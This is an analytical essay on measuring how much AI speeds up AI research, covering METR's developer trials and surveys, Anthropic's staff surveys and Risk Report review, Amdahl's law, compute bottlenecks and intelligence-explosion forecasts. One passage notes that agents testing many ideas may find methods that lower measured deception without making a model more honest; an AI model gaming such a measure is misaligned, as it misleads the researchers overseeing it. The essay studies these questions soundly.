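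Wang (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models and reported the result in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two other new models scored near chance. Astra's score doesn't show that judgement got worse, since a model that guesses will score below 50% almost half the time. Only a score far below chance would suggest that a model systematically favours proposals that experts reject. But the rerun gives no sign that judgement has improved, while coding improved rapidly over the same months.

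Training may explain part of the difference. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. It may take a year to see whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which research will succeed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems sometimes beat experts at predicting benchmark results. The two results are compatible, because a model might be good at predicting a benchmark score but poor at recognising whether a safety proposal addresses an important problem, a judgement for which there is no agreed score.

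According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the study sampled, but said that Codex helped to generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. But an agent can contribute valuable ideas without judging which are worth pursuing, for example if it makes 20 suggestions and a researcher picks out the good one.

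### When agents can test every idea

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. At first glance, this suggests that agents are already better than experts at choosing research ideas.

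All ten failures were measurable, so an agent could find out whether an idea worked by trying it. This makes judgement much less important. Suppose that 30% of an expert's ideas would work, but only 5% of an agent's. An expert who tests three ideas has a 66% chance of finding at least one that works:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

An agent that tests 60 ideas has a 95% chance:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The agent wins even though its average idea is only one-sixth as likely to work as the expert's. If each had to pick one idea without testing any, the expert would succeed 30% of the time, and an agent that could not tell its good ideas from its bad ones would succeed 5% of the time. *TASTE* tests that kind of choice, so its results are compatible with those of the August study. The percentages in this example are invented, and the real agents' ideas may have been better than this, but the agents could have won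 without better ideas.

Trying many ideas helps only if the measure is sound. With 60 attempts, an agent is also more likely to find a method that lowers measured deception without making the model more honest. Researchers can reduce that risk by testing the best-scoring method on new examples, preferably with a different measure of deception.

Labs can repeat experiments on small models many times because each takes little compute, but no lab can carry out 60 large training runs to see which recipe is best. Labs therefore try ideas on small models and then have to judge which gains will hold at full size. For example, the agents' method in Anthropic's earlier project on weak supervisors did not transfer cleanly to models of commercial size.

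## Estimating how much faster researchers work

An agent can do a task well without saving anybody much time, for example if checking the result takes a person as long as doing the work would have. The speed-up for a piece of work is

speed-up = time needed without AI / time needed with AI

A task that takes six hours by hand and two with an agent has a speed-up of 3. But people normally do a task only once, so a lab observes only one of these times. To estimate the other, it can ask its staff to guess, use records of how they worked, or run a trial that randomly assigns which tasks people may use AI for.

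### Procedures, costs and typical errors

Surveys are the least expensive method per person. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, about what AI had done for their work. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200, or roughly $49,000 in all. Respondents usually overestimate how much AI helps, because they have to imagine how the same month would have gone without it. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so those who did may also be unusual.

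Records of working time remove part of the guesswork. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used one month of Claude Code sessions from seven METR staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed for the work, and the messages staff typed gave a rough idea of how long they had actually spent. This method takes little effort because the logs already exist. However, the estimate assumes a general engineer, while people mostly do tasks they specialise in. If the model estimates two hours for a job that a specialist would finish in 40 minutes by hand and in 20 with an agent, the method reports a speed-up of 6 when the real one is 2. METR had also checked the model's estimates against only 34 known times.

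A randomized trial directly measures how long comparable tasks take without AI, but it is expensive. METR's first trial paid 16 developers $150 an hour for roughly 490 hours of work, or about $74,000 in total. METR expects such trials to cost more as AI improves, because doing tasks by hand will take increasingly longer than doing them with AI. These trials typically err by missing the tasks people refuse to do without AI.

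### METR's 2025 trial

METR ran that trial from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers described each task before starting it. METR then randomly assigned the task to allow or disallow AI, and the developer recorded how long it took. Random assignment should have spread hard and easy tasks about evenly between the two conditions.

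Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%. At these rates, a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken 48. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a speed-up.

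This is partly because these developers knew their code very well. AI did worse in large, complex projects, where much of the necessary knowledge was undocumented. To see how the developers spent their time, METR labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in segments of about ten seconds.

The slowdown was measured in a small group using tools that are now several generations old, so it is weak evidence about a researcher working with agents in December 2026. The gap between people's estimates of their speed and their measured speed is still relevant, because labs continue to rely on their staff's estimates. METR knows of no other study that collected both a survey and a field experiment from the same people on the same measure. It is unknown whether people still misjudge their speed by as much.

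### Developers who would not give up AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published the raw results in February and warned that they were an unreliable guide to the real effect.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
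|---|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Ten of the original group, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| New developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero effect. But the main problem was that some tasks and people were missing from the data. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

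Another developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out such tasks can lower the measured speed-up. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours either way, and two that take 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speed-up of 2.8. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured speed-up is 1, meaning no gain.

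METR thinks the bias is limited because it seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks. That is only partly reassuring, since two of the ten tasks in the invented week account for the entire gain. METR also says it is probably missing the heaviest AI users, who may be of most interest.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the hardest of these tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. The time spent on each task was hard to measure too, because developers often did something unrelated while an agent worked. A developer who supervises three agents for an hour can't easily say how much of that hour each task took.

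Based on its conversations with participants, METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it considered its data very weak evidence of how much more. It has proposed shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would drive away even more of those who rely on AI and make effects harder to detect. Giving everyone a fixed task would also keep developers from selecting tasks, but the trial would then study work that nobody had chosen to do. In a lab's own trial, unlike METR's, every researcher assigned to work without AI would also fall behind on the next model.

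### What staff at the labs report

Labs have mostly estimated this by asking their staff. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and examined how staff used Claude Code. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. They estimated both years in the same survey, so the reported growth depends on how accurately they remembered the earlier year.

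The average also depends on how Anthropic converted survey answers into numbers. Its questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, offered ranges such as getting 40–60% more done in the same time, with a top option of anything over 100%. About 14% of respondents chose the top option. Counting each of them as 200% instead of 110% would raise the company's average by almost 13 percentage points.

Anthropic saw rough support for the 50% figure in its code records, where engineers merged 67% more changes per day after the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. However, both figures measure how much people produce, so they could agree and still overstate the gain if some of the extra changes were hardly worth making.

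On average, respondents reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of work and producing considerably more. But some spent much more time on tasks they did with Claude, which would count as a slowdown if only time were measured. Several of them had to clean up or make sense of the code it wrote. Others chose to test more thoroughly, or kept working on a problem they would once have abandoned.

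Anthropic acknowledged METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up, but replied that its staff tend not to give Claude the kinds of task that had slowed METR's developers down. Skill in choosing tasks may well make the real speed-up higher at Anthropic, but it doesn't make people's estimates of that speed-up more accurate. METR's developers could also choose not to use AI on tasks where it was allowed, and they still misjudged its effect.

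OpenAI's November 2026 report covers both its researchers' views and how they spend their time. It groups time allocation with agent usage as an input, and researchers' views with research activity as part of the process, so it treats neither as an output. This is sensible, because a researcher who used to spend the morning writing code and now spends it reviewing agents' code has a different job but isn't necessarily doing it faster. The interviews are still useful because complaints about careless output and poor research judgement help explain where saved time goes.

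Anthropic now also uses surveys as evidence in its safety documents. According to METR, the company surveyed fewer than 20 people for each of the Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 system cards, and polled 130 on Slack for the Mythos card.

### METR's review of the February Risk Report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic also used the Opus 4.6 survey to argue that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker model from the company, causing a catastrophe by automating research in some field. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the argument depended mainly on whether 16 staff members thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

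In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged that the survey provided little evidence for this.

The most serious problem was the choice of answers. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic would have recorded 16 votes for "unlikely", even though few readers would call a 40% chance very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

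The sample was also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers believed that the model met the threshold, a random group of 16 would still have a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) of including none of them. METR considered this a minor issue and worried more about calibration, meaning whether things people give a 30% chance turn out to be true about 30% of the time. Its own trial had given it reason to doubt people's judgement of how AI affects their work, and here the staff had to judge what a model they might barely have used could do with better software.

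The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told respondents at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five of the 16 nevertheless gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But checking only the inconvenient answers could move the result only toward "unlikely". Nobody followed up with the other 11, some of whom may also have misread the question.

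Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR expected the company to correct the statement and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, so it dropped two objections from an updated version of its review but kept its other criticisms.

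METR based its agreement about the risk on other evidence, including its tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field during months of public use. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but let METR publish it without redactions.

METR also objected to how the survey's results were used to assess the risk. Even if AI can't replace a researcher, it might still dramatically accelerate research. Progress could become much faster if agents did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only set the direction.

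### When output doubles and value doesn't

In Anthropic's 2025 study, respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. They mentioned interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests and exploratory work that wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. Such work makes "times faster" ambiguous, because it has no earlier, slower version to compare with.

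Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and, without AI, completes ten analyses of four hours each. The team values each analysis at 10 points. With AI, an analysis takes three hours, and the researcher completes 12 of them in 36 hours. The researcher spends the other four hours making eight dashboards, which take half an hour each and are worth one point each. A dashboard would have taken four hours by hand, so nobody used to make them.

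| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items completed per week | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Hours needed for the original ten analyses | 40 | 30 | 1.33 |
| Hours needed for all 20 items | 80 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Value per week, in points | 100 | 128 | 1.28 |

Output has doubled, but its value has risen by only 28%. The researcher could truthfully report working 1.33 times as fast if asked about last year's tasks, or twice as fast if asked about this year's. The second figure is also easy to inflate. If each dashboard would have taken 12 hours by hand, the speed-up would be 3.6, even with the same output and value. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code is open to the same objection because it counts the extra work in full.

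The 27% is also ambiguous because Anthropic asked for a percentage of "the work" without specifying a unit. In the example, the dashboards make up 40% of the items but 10% of the hours.

New work can also be worth far more than the work it displaces. One of those dashboards might reveal a fault that would have ruined a month of training. An Anthropic researcher described running many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to a problem, which would have been far too expensive with people. In such cases, measuring the time saved on existing tasks would miss most of the benefit.

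METR designed its 2026 survey to separate how much faster people worked from how much more valuable their work became. The median respondent reported a speed-up of 3 times, while the median reported increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected a gap but was surprised that it wasn't larger.

The estimates range from 1.4 to 2 even though they all came from the same people, which is a reason for caution. METR asked respondents how many months equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI the team would need, and what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say they could have produced half its value in one month. Respondents' answers to the first and third questions weren't consistent in this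 way.

METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, though the employees may have overcorrected or may do different work. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public results for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

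METR recommends that future surveys at AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that the respondents be managers or people who study productivity. Managers are better placed to notice that nobody uses the dashboards, although a manager with a target for AI use also has an incentive to report a large gain. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but the question was hypothetical. To test such answers more strictly, METR suggests that some respondents in a future survey actually lose access for that month.

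## Working out the effect on the pace of development

Even if researchers finish part of their work several times faster, the next model may not arrive much sooner. A researcher who codes faster may still have to wait for a colleague's approval, for chips to run an experiment, or for a training run to end. The next improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Simple formulas describe how much each of these reduces the gain, but their inputs are often guesses.

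### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors can speed up a program only to a limited extent, because part of the program has to run one step at a time and extra processors don't make that part faster. The same reasoning applies to any job in which only some of the steps get faster.

Say that a job takes one unit of time without AI. Let *p* be the fraction of that time that goes on work AI can speed up, and let *s* be how many times faster that work becomes. The rest of the job still takes 1 − *p*, and the faster part now takes *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

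speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If 60% of the work becomes 8 times faster, the job takes 0.4 + 0.6/8 = 0.475 of the original time, so it is 2.1 times faster overall. Most of the remaining time is spent on work done without AI. Even if the 60% took no time at all, the job would be only 1/0.4, or 2.5, times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that share is 8 times faster | Speed-up if that share takes no time |
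|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 10 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 20 |

The share *p* refers to working time before AI, not to AI's share of the code. If researchers used to spend 30% of their hours writing code, an AI that wrote all of it instantly would make them 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast.

The law also describes a one-time change. A lab whose speed-up rises from 1 to 2.1 and stays there works faster than before, but it will keep getting faster only if *p* or *s* keeps rising.

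### Sessions that wait for a person

Anthropic has published a figure that seems to fit this formula well. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own staff, reported that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes the figure as an example of people slowing down an otherwise automated process.

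If Claude works for 20 minutes of a 100-minute session and spends the other 80 waiting for the person to reply, a model that works twice as fast would shorten the session to 90 minutes, a speed-up of 1.11. An infinitely fast model would shorten it to 80 minutes, a speed-up of 1.25. With the original model, the session would take 60 minutes if the person replied twice as quickly, and 20 minutes if there were no waiting at all, a speed-up of 5.

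The 80% is the share of the sessions' time spent waiting, so it does not show that research at Anthropic would go five times faster without people. A waiting session costs very little, and a researcher who moves between five such sessions could be busy all day with, on average, one agent working at any moment. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

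Human attention is a more convincing limit. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. If they read it all, they could at most double their agents' output before reading took up the whole week. In practice, employees monitor the agents' work and build tools that show them what the agents are doing.

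This monitoring is new work, and Amdahl's law in its basic form doesn't include it. Hochstein connects it to an old idea from safety research, that automation gives people a different kind of work instead of simply less of it. In the example with a speed-up of 2.1, suppose checking the agents takes 10% of the time the whole job used to take. The new total is then 0.575 of the original time, and the speed-up falls to 1.7.

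### Adding computing power

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas on. Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. A simple one for AI research is

progress = *L*^0.5 × *C*^0.5

Here *L* is effective labour, meaning people's work plus whatever AI adds to it, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. Both start at 1. Doubling both doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by √2, or about 1.41. If the speed-up of 2.1 carries over fully into effective labour, progress becomes only 1.45 times as fast, despite the eightfold gain on most of the work.

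The exponents of 0.5 are an assumption, and so is the ease with which labour can replace computing power. Researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully, stop hopeless runs early, or write code that wastes less computing. Economists measure how far such replacement can go with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. The more general formula is

progress = (0.5 × *L*^*ρ* + 0.5 × *C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

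As *σ* approaches 1, this turns into the simpler formula. The table keeps computing power fixed and multiplies labour by 2, 10 and 400.

| How easily labour replaces computing | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily (*σ* = 2) | 1.46 | 4.3 | 110 |
| Moderately (*σ* = 1) | 1.41 | 3.2 | 20 |
| With difficulty (*σ* = 0.5) | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Hardly at all (*σ* near 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

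The 400-fold increase in labour is based on an estimate by Chan and colleagues. In their September 2026 analysis of a possible intelligence explosion, they estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day, so that capacity equals about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The low end, 2 million, is 400 times a staff of 5,000. The estimate assumes that AI systems are as good as experts and cost no more to run than today's, and that the company uses all of this capacity to run AI researchers rather than keeping some for experiments.

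The first three rows of the table give nearly the same answer when labour doubles, so a lab that has seen only modest gains in labour can't easily tell from its own results which row applies. But the answers differ enormously when labour grows a hundredfold.

The best-known attempt to estimate *σ* from data, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), was inconclusive. Labour and computing were strong substitutes in its baseline model, but *σ* was about zero in a second model that allows for experiments near the scale of the largest training runs. The paper had limited data on research computing and wages.

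The second model matters because ideas that help small models don't always help large ones. Suppose a lab has enough computing power for 100 tests, and each has to be 1% of the size of its main training run to be informative. If the next main run is four times as large and the lab has no more computing power for research, it can run only 25. More efficient training methods don't solve this by themselves. As Chan and colleagues note, they reduce the computing power needed for the main run and the experiments in the same proportion, so a lab that uses the savings to train a more capable model still needs bigger experiments. But researchers already predict some results at large scale from very small models, and further research might improve those predictions.

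Some evidence from inside the labs suggests that computing power is scarce. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to training experiments with such models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, which suggests that researchers had other experiments waiting. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record that month, but OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone.

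The AI researcher Noam Brown, whom Pistillo and colleagues cite, thinks that a lab employing all the most brilliant people in the world would probably progress more slowly than today's labs if it had a hundredth of their computing power. The simple formula also predicts this, so his view is not necessarily evidence for a very low *σ*. With exponents of 0.5, the lab would need 100 times the effective labour to make up for having less computing power.

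### When better models speed up the research

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it further. Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends on how fast ideas get harder to find.

Their model compares the quality of a lab's software, *A*, with its effective research labour, *E*:

growth rate of *A* = *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β* (times a constant)

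The exponent *λ* describes how much extra labour helps. It is 1 if doubling the workforce doubles the growth rate, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* describes how much harder ideas become to find. If it is 1, the same workforce improves the software half as fast, in percentage terms, every time quality doubles.

Once AI does all the research, doubling software quality also doubles the workforce, for example because twice as many AI researchers can run on the same chips. The larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^*λ*, while the harder ideas divide it by 2^*β*. Chan and colleagues write the ratio *λ*/*β* as *r*. The growth rate rises if *r* is greater than 1, stays constant if *r* equals 1, and falls if *r* is less than 1.

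The table shows how many months each doubling of software quality would take, if the first took 4.5.

| Case | *λ* | *β* | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 1.40 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Fading | 0.70 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 8.6 |

The first row uses the values in Chan and colleagues, who averaged Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research. The 4.5-month figure comes from a separate estimate of how fast training has become more efficient. If those values held and nothing else slowed progress, it would be more than ten times as fast after about 17 months.

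That result is much less certain than it looks. The central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three fields the 90% interval includes values below 1. A *λ* of 1.40 is also suspiciously high, because doubling the workforce would then make progress 2.6 times as fast. Duplicated effort, which Chan and colleagues themselves list as a friction, should push *λ* below 1.

A likely explanation, which they acknowledge, is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years as the research workforce, so a statistical estimate can count progress that came from more chips as the researchers' work. If half of the credit belongs to computing, *λ* falls from 1.40 to 0.70 and the explosion becomes a slowdown, as the last row of the table shows. The half is only an illustration, but it matches the share assumed in the production function with exponents of 0.5.

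*r* could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining and count a more capable model only as additional researchers. Many mediocre researchers may never replace one very good one, in which case better models add more to research than a headcount suggests.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has developed much of this argument, and its researcher Tom Davidson is one of Chan's co-authors. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2025 Forethought paper by Daniel Eth and Davidson for the idea that progress could become super-exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. In July 2026, Davidson and three co-authors extended the analysis to hardware. They found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce explosive growth even if some tasks stayed hard to automate.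 Their mathematical condition is that research labour and output grow to infinity in a finite time, which no real lab can achieve. *r* must also eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

All of this describes a lab in which AI does everything. If people still do a fixed 10% of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of 10, however fast the models do the rest. The loop can continue only if the models also take over some of that 10%.

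*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model of research in which tasks depend on one another. Gains in efficiency let a lab run more AI research on the same chips, while gains in capability shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Amdahl's law illustrates the difference. If agents do 80% of the work 8 times faster, the overall speed-up is 3.3. Making the agents twice as fast raises it to 4.0, while halving the human share from 20% to 10% raises it to 4.7. So a more efficient model and a more capable one can affect the loop differently, even if both count as the same amount of progress. The paper leaves other uses of computing, including experiments, to future research.

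### Whether automation will do more than sustain the pace

AI progress has always depended on growing inputs. Sunehag notes that economists have found, across many industries, that research effort keeps rising while each unit of effort produces less. If AI research is similar, a lab has to keep increasing its effort to maintain the same pace, and automation may just supply that extra effort without speeding up progress.

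The usual sources of growth may also be weakening. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow, which would slow progress before counting any speedup from automation. Suppose a lab has kept a steady pace by doubling both its staff and its compute every year, but then its staff stops growing and its compute grows only 1.5-fold a year. With exponents of 0.5 on labour and compute, agents would have to make each researcher 2.7 times as effective every year to keep research input doubling. The lab's researchers would report very large productivity gains even though its models were improving no faster than before.

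Experiments also take time that extra researchers can't remove. If a lab needs six months to produce a model and the final training run takes three of them, doing everything else instantly would only double the pace. Labs can avoid some of this delay by improving a model repeatedly after its main run, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same level with less training. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much these approaches can help.

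A real acceleration could still be temporary. Sunehag describes an S-shaped pattern in which a new method spreads slowly, then brings rapid gains, and finally runs out of easy uses. Coding agents may be in the stage of rapid gains. Progress can also speed up while each improvement takes more total computation, if people's time was what limited progress before.

Those who expect acceleration to continue reply that the tasks still done by people will be automated too. Pistillo and colleagues base this argument on Amdahl's law itself. Moving from 60% to 70% automation raises the maximum speed-up from 2.5 to 3.3 times, while going from 90% to 95% raises it from 10 to 20 times. The more a lab has automated, the more it loses by leaving the next step to a person, especially if its competitors don't. At Anthropic, the share of AI R&D that Claude leads has already risen from under 1% to 26% in six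 months. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, after its autumn review of Anthropic, saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

A strong incentive to automate a step doesn't make a model good at it, though, and recent models have scored near chance on research judgement, one of the steps still left. Labs also keep people in some steps on purpose, such as the decision to release a model, and could continue to do so even after a model could do them. For the next year or so, the reply still seems the stronger case, because most of the work at Anthropic was still under close human direction in August, which leaves a lot to automate before only the hardest steps remain. Over a longer period the answer depends on *σ* and *r*, and there is little data on either. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they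 divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would help to estimate *r*.

### Forecasts and targets for full automation

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its most aggressive recent forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

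A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The test compares a lab run only by AI with a lab run only by people. A model could pass while a mixed team was still better than either, so companies might still use human researchers.

The biggest influence on the forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone (roughly 2^0.8). METR would not have been surprised if the true overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, which the same conversion turns into 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold from AI alone.

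Speeding up progress 1.7-fold requires more than making staff 1.7 times as productive. Effective labour would have to be 2.9 times as large (1.7²) with exponents of 0.5, or 5.7 times as large with a *σ* of 0.5. Both figures are well above the 1.4- to 2-fold gains in value that technical workers reported in METR's spring survey, though few respondents had access to Anthropic's internal models, and the models have improved since.

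The group used several methods, which mostly extend recent trends.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress continuing |
| Extending self-reported gains in labour | Mid-2028 | Staff judging their own gains correctly |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | A short series, graded by Claude |
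| Extending the gain in research speed per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | How much AI was already helping a year ago |
| Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Software progress feeding on itself, with *r* above 1 |
| The group's full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7-fold figure | February 2027 | AI judgement that already matches a median researcher's |

Several of the methods rely on evidence from the same company, so the fairly close agreement between the dates is less reassuring than it looks. The earliest date is the hardest to believe. In a typical run of the full model that fits the 1.7-fold figure, AI had the research judgement of a median researcher by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with *TASTE*. When the group also required the model to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the predicted dates moved later.

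Before November, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by that month. Either the model was badly wrong or the measurement is too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model but couldn't reach strong conclusions about what was wrong with it.

The AI Futures Project has changed its views repeatedly within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because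 of faster growth in METR's time horizons and how impressive Opus 4.6 was.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecast dates only slightly. The group had begun to prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, which assumes that the gain beyond 1 keeps doubling, so a speed-up of 2 would become 3, then 5, then 9. Three months later the group had moved its forecast to 2027. It is sensible to change a forecast when evidence arrives, but a forecast that one report can move this far is likely to move again.

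*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other reactions to the same report. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicts very rapid progress soon, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. These predictions don't independently confirm the 2027 date, and Mowshowitz also covers many sceptics.

Surveys of AI researchers have given much later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. That was 13 years sooner than the median in a survey one year earlier. Outperforming people at every task is a harder milestone than automating AI research, and the 2023 survey came before coding agents were in wide use. Sarma and colleagues want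 independent groups to test the models behind such forecasts, because the field has too few forecasts whose outcomes are known.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set targets of September 2026 for AI at the level of a research intern and March 2028 for more advanced AI research, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Fortune (2026) explains that the automated researcher planned for 2028, unlike the intern, could also set its own research questions.

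OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards the second goal. In its September report, it doesn't calculate the 2028 date from its measurements of agents' work, and it warns that overall progress probably won't be as fast as the growth in figures such as agents' running time. Meeting the first goal is only modest evidence that OpenAI will meet the second, which also requires good research judgement.

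Pistillo and colleagues cite the OpenAI target to support their claim that companies expect to have no people left in the process between 2027 and 2028. They read too much into the target, since OpenAI describes a researcher "that can work under human supervision" and says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full RSI.

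## Checking whether models are improving faster

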